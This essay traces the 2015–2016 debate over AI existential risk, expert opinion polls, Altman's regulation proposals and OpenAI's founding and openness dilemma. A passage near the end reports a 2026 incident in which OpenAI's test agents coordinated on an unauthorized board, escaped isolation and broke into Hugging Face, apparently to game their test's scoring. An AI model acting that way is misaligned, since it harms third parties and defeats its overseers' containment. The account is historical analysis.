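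Russell's point about malice did not answer Ng's argument that the danger was too distant to work on. Dafoe and Russell replied to that argument much as Hawking had on Reddit, saying that work should start well before the danger is near. They wrote that anyone who ignores dangers more than 25 years away should, by the same logic, ignore climate change. The comparison is imperfect because in 2016 scientists could measure carbon dioxide and knew what produced it, whereas nobody could examine a superintelligence or say what kind of program it would be. Early work on AI safety could still be useful, but only if many possible designs shared some of the same problems. The 2015 research document took the view that they did.

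### Who counted as an expert

Musk, Hawking and Gates had never worked in AI research, as their critics often pointed out. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked why anyone should let "random, unsupported comments" from famous people outweigh the views of those who built the systems. In May the writer Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, opened *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* with the same complaint and then quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. LeCun himself had said that most people who asked what would stop an AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists".

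In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos called such celebrities "expanding experts", because they carried the authority they had earned in one field into another. He followed their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and recommended that governments include them. Neri and Cozman, by contrast, had counted the celebrities as experts. Galanos's criticism applies well to the headlines of 2014, but less well to the open letter, since leading AI researchers signed the letter and helped write its research document.

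Alexander answered Naam with a list of prominent AI researchers, either highly cited professors or industry scientists with good records, who had made strong statements about extreme risk or about a fairly near "singularity", when AI would surpass people and change the world beyond recognition. Besides Russell, it included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Richard Sutton, who cowrote the standard textbook on learning by trial and error, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, Alan Turing and Irving Good. The list was enough to refute the claim that no real expert was worried. But Alexander had gone looking for such people, so his list doesn't show how common they were, and a researcher could expect a singularity without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, thought machines would end human dominance and welcomed the prospect.

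Many skeptics had also signed the open letter, including LeCun, Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Dileep George, cofounder of the AI company Vicarious. George told Popular Science that the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Suleyman said at a conference in London that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" (Allen, 2015, *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering*). He described AI as a tool that people control and limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. Their views did not contradict the letter, because it asked only for research. But Suleyman's description assumes that people will keep control, which was one of the things the research was supposed to establish.

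LeCun thought that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for some thought and precautions. Etzioni also told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. Alexander concluded from such concessions that the camps barely disagreed, since both wanted a few capable people to start work without a panic or a ban. He thought they still disagreed about when to prepare, and that the answer depended mainly on whether a hard takeoff was possible. But he overstated the agreement, because Ng doubted that anyone could do useful work yet and Suleyman thought the subject was crowding out better ones.

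### What the polls asked

Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought with a poll. In March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AI society AAAI sent a one-question anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, members it had honored for long and significant contributions. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied.

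| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that September he published the results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked the fellows whether it was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the people best known for worrying about AI as unworried. They also noted that three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. In his 2014 essay, Etzioni had written that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating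 humanity, which looks rash given that six of the fellows expected superintelligence in that time.

Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey that Bostrom had used, which did ask about consequences. More than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But that figure combines merely bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, and across the whole survey, fewer than a third of the people approached replied. In a November reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data.

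AI Impacts, which studies forecasts about AI, ran a far larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, but their answers suggest that the field neither expects catastrophe nor considers the idea absurd.

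### Ng's claims in 2026

Ng was right that AI needed new ideas, but one of the most important was already available when he spoke. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun recalls that around 2015 Bengio's laboratory brought "attention mechanisms" to researchers' notice. These let a program give more weight to the most relevant parts of its data. In 2017 Google researchers based the transformer on them, which made today's language models possible. These models still read vastly more text than any person, so the difference in learning that Ng noticed remains. Even so, they have become excellent translators, and they can write software and prove new theorems.

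They also passed the school science tests that Etzioni had mentioned. He later named further signs that advanced AI might be close. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists several, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Models have since passed limited Turing tests, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though not everywhere a human could drive.

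Companies have also combined intelligence with autonomy in agents, programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 joined the break-in. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

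The investigation was short. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research (2026), another AI safety organization, spent six days in all at OpenAI, and nearly all their data came from a single week in July. They agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. This evidence is enough to establish that the agents seriously harmed another company's security without anyone telling them to attack it. The finding does not depend on whether the agents were conscious or malicious.

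LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the incident. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the closed environments that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the design. But a program that pursues its task by means its makers did not want is close to what Russell had warned of, and a leading laboratory had made the kind of mistakes that LeCun once thought unlikely to occur together.

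The incident counts most heavily against Ng's timescale. AI that misbehaves in ways its makers did not intend became a practical problem after eleven years, not hundreds. The incident also counts against the comfort Etzioni took from the separation of intelligence and autonomy. It does not affect Ng's claim about sentience or his concern about jobs, and the agents came nowhere near threatening humanity's survival. It is harder to decide whether Ng was wrong to call early work unproductive. Russell and his coauthors included both containment and the manipulation of reward signals in their list of problems, but a breach of containment is an ordinary security failure, and nobody in 2015 could have tested agents like these.

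Ng has not changed his mind about extinction. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that in September 2026 Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of spreading fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century. His argument in 2015 was mostly about timing, but he now focuses more on his opponents' motives. Constantin's publication looked into the latest wave of warnings and found that people were imitating one another rather than running a coordinated campaign.

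LeCun points to the limits of current models. He considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*) and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, which gives him a commercial interest in the claim. In Seoul in October, he said that outside mathematics and software development, AI mostly replays what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields. He thus rejects a hard takeoff, and nothing that happened up to 2026 has refuted that view.

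Skeptics can no longer say that only outsiders worry about AI. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Forlini writes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Bengio once told MIT Technology Review that machines "are still so stupid". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the warnings of September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is at least a million times Ng's figure for a century, though Hubinger and Ng have both spent years building or studying these systems.

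## Sam Altman's posts and the launch of OpenAI

Hawking wanted research on controlling AI to begin at once, while Ng thought it was too early for such work. A third group agreed with Hawking about the danger but decided to build AI themselves and share it. The most outspoken member of this group in early 2015 was Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator (YC), which makes small early investments in startups.

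### Altman's two posts

On February 25, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*, Altman published the first of two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for roughly what Bostrom called superintelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen but would probably not kill everyone, whereas SMI might. He also noted that people already feared the other big threats. He therefore ranked SMI first because of how bad the worst case would be, and he gave no probability for it.

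Like Bostrom, whose book he recommended, Altman argued that superhuman machine intelligence could kill everyone without malice, because people were in the way of some other goal. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because we don't want bacteria in the way, not because we bear them ill will. He also wrote that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that most AI programs try to maximize a "fitness function", a measure of success, and often do so in ways nobody predicted.

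Altman was less convincing about timing. He wrote that machine intelligence was improving at a double exponential rate, because human-written programs and computing power were growing exponentially and self-improving software would add further exponential growth. Progress might therefore look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". This assumes that each improvement is not much harder than the last, but nobody had measured that difficulty, which is a term in Bostrom's equation. Altman also conceded that 40 years had brought little progress on learning and creativity, and he would not say whether SMI was ten years away or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that SMI would be dangerous but be sure that it was very far off or would never come.

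In the second post, Altman argued that the United States and every other country should regulate SMI, although he generally believed that governments regulated technology too much. He worried that people might use machine intelligence to attack, say, financial markets or air traffic control, and that an SMI might act unpredictably by accident. He proposed five measures.

1. Governments would monitor progress. They would look for groups that seemed to be training a powerful machine intelligence or getting help from one, and companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how.
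2. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers would have to take precautions. Altman suggested computers with no network connection, human intervention at each round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
3. The first SMI would have to obey built-in rules. It could not harm humanity directly or indirectly, it should detect any other SMI under development without acting against it, and otherwise it should have no effect on the world.
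4. Governments would give plenty of money to groups that complied, especially for safety research.
5. Governments would also start on a long-term plan for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version Altman could offer was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

A government could have started on the first and fourth measures in 2015. Altman doubted that the precautions would prevent anything except honest mistakes, because people would always be the weak link. He also admitted that nobody knew how to build the third measure's rules into a machine. "Do no harm to humanity" is the kind of requirement that, according to the open letter's research document, nobody could yet write down in full.

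### "Someone other than Google"

On June 4, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, Mike Curtis, interviewed Altman on stage at the company's Open Air conference. Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that some "great companies" would come first. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, listed the remark among Altman's "most choice thoughts" of the day, along with others on a financial bubble and nuclear power.

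At 108 characters, the remark would have fit in a tweet. On its own, it makes Altman sound cheerfully indifferent, but in the same interview he said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, noted that $100 billion was four orders of magnitude more than FLI's grant program.

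The audience did not know that Altman was already planning an AI laboratory. Ten days earlier he had emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation". The messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out in the two men's later lawsuit or that OpenAI published.

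Even if Altman is right that nobody can stop AI, a new competitor makes the world safer only if it has a fair chance of finishing first and is careful enough to offset any haste it causes among its rivals. Altman does not discuss that haste in the email or explain what was wrong with Google. In a later interview, quoted by a reader of *OpenAI Email Archives*, the same compilation on the site LessWrong, Musk said OpenAI existed because Google's cofounder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough.

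On June 24 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, would govern it and decide what was good for the world when that was unclear. They would keep discussing which work to release. Altman also suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before he published a letter on regulation, although he had publicly asked for regulators and had promised in May that the laboratory would support all regulation. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

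Around July, Altman hosted a dinner in Menlo Park, California, for possible recruits. Musk and Sutskever came, as did Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic. The guests discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, according to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023).

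### The launch

OpenAI announced its launch on December 11, during the year's biggest technical conference on AI. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company whose goal was to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Seven other engineers and scientists were founding members: Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata and Trevor Blackwell. Bengio was one of the advisers.

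The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. Together they had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The figure was Musk's idea. On November 22 he had told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever the others did not provide. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that several technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion", although the money had only been pledged.

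Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, gave the danger half a sentence, saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They did not mention that one co-chair considered the technology the greatest threat to human survival. Musk had written to Altman three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000.

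The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's launch announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day of the launch, including the founders' belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. On OpenAI's own page, still dated December 11, 2015, the phrase now ends "as possible". The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on December 8 do not contain "safely", so someone added it in the three days before the launch.

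The announcement ended with a Twitter handle, @open_ai, but much of the early discussion took place on blogs. The blog Nuit Blanche (2015) collected several posts, including one by Ben Goertzel, who had long worked on human-level AI. In *OpenAI*, Goertzel was delighted: "a BILLION freakin' dollars, for open-source AI, wow!!" The philosopher Patrick Lin was more skeptical. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quotes him asking "who gets to define what the good outcome is" and pointing out that things can still go wrong without a profit motive. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, published in Fortune, Lashinsky (2015) did not share the founders' fear, because history suggested to him that people eventually harness their technologies.

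### Many AIs or one

Musk and Altman explained the reasoning behind OpenAI to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes at length. Musk said that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Altman expected that OpenAI's work would eventually surpass human intelligence, but that everyone, not only Google, would be able to use it.

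Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if there were instead one AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

This argument relies on a balance of power, so it holds only if the AIs are roughly equal. Defense must also be about as easy as attack, since a thousand well-meaning owners cannot help if one person can do irreparable harm before they respond. Most importantly, the owners must be able to control their machines. In February Altman had feared that an SMI could wipe people out while pursuing some goal of its own, and giving everybody a copy of such a machine would increase the danger.

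Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, made that objection on December 17. He thought that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI at all, people should "cry tears of joy", because they had no right to expect that anyone would control the first one. He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and tests his until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral skips the tests because he wants to be first.

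Suppose Dr. Good is *L* months ahead and needs *S* months for testing. He can finish safely before Dr. Amoral does only if

L > S

If Dr. Good publishes everything he knows, *L* falls to about zero, and Dr. Amoral can download the designs and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander wrote that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. This matters most in a hard takeoff, because the first machine is soon beyond anyone's reach and nobody can correct Dr. Amoral's mistake.

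Alexander had two reasons to think a hard takeoff was possible. He estimated that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also suspected that the human brain is limited by constraints such as the width of the birth canal, which do not apply to computers, so programmers who had the basic principles might need little more than additional hardware. Both arguments are analogies, and neither shows that a takeoff would take weeks rather than decades.

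He argued that a machine more capable than its makers might be hard to control, because programs rarely do what their programmers want the first time. When Google Maps occasionally directed drivers off cliffs, Google could patch it, but a more capable machine might resist the patch. He added that tests on an early version would not show that a later one was safe, because a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble than one as intelligent as a cow.

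The case for openness therefore changes with the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of control:

| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Sharing keeps any one owner from gaining too much power | Outsiders have time to help find faults, but careless people can run faulty systems |
| Hard takeoff | The first user gains overwhelming power, so sharing may help Dr. Evil | The most careless builder may release something nobody can stop |

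Alexander granted that OpenAI's model made the most sense if takeoff was slow. In that case there would be many AIs of similar ability, people would have time to adjust them, and the main worry would be who owned them. But he did not think preventing a monopoly justified the risk. He wrote that governments could break up a monopoly and that software costs almost nothing to copy. He did not consider even a world run by Google to be "on the same scale" as extinction.

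The founders had a good answer to that last point. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential risk, as Bostrom defined the term, because humanity would lose its future for good. The founders did fear this. In February 2016 Musk attributed to DeepMind a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Brockman and Sutskever later told him that one of OpenAI's goals was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). They could also have replied that OpenAI had no lead to give away in 2015. Its early papers could still help a careless group catch up with a careful one elsewhere, but publishing was less risky for OpenAI than it would be for the leading laboratory.

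Alexander imagined a hard takeoff in which an AI went from being as clever as a cow on January 1 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and starting to build a ring around the sun by February 1. Progress has instead been spread over eleven years and visible at several competing companies, so the takeoff has so far been slow by his standard. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's own agents showed that control has not been easy. Events have therefore come closest to the mixed case, in which openness both helps and harms.

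### What the founders wrote in private

Altman told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", but three weeks earlier he had planned an exception. In an email on November 20, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied about the corporate structure and did not mention the rule. In its announcement, OpenAI said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. It did not mention the rule either, and the only public hint of the exception was the word "safely".

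On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the archive sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever summarized Alexander's argument accurately and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the laboratory got nearer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", according to the copy OpenAI published in March 2024.

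Sutskever's plan answers much of Alexander's objection, because a laboratory that stops publishing in time keeps its lead and can use it for testing. But the plan gives up part of what Altman had promised Levy. If the laboratory closest to powerful AI keeps its methods secret, other people may benefit from its products but cannot build an equally powerful AI to counter it. The plan also depends on the laboratory recognizing when to stop publishing.

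The founders soon made their reservations public. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might not immediately share "a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the answer, which departed from the promise Altman had made to Levy just over three months earlier.

### What became of the plan

OpenAI's nonprofit raised far less than the $1 billion in its announcement. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*. That July, Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware, still far more than donors were giving.

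According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), the founders and Musk agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, but Musk demanded majority ownership and full control, and he left in February 2018 after the others refused. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, and chose which messages to include. Still, the emails show that he had doubts about a pure nonprofit from the start. In his reply of November 20, 2015, he wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company).

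In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI also gave outsiders access to its later language models through its own servers instead of publishing the models. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls.

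Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. The next year he sued, arguing that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the founding mission. He lost on May 18, 2026, because he had brought his claims too late, and the verdict did not settle whether they had betrayed the mission.
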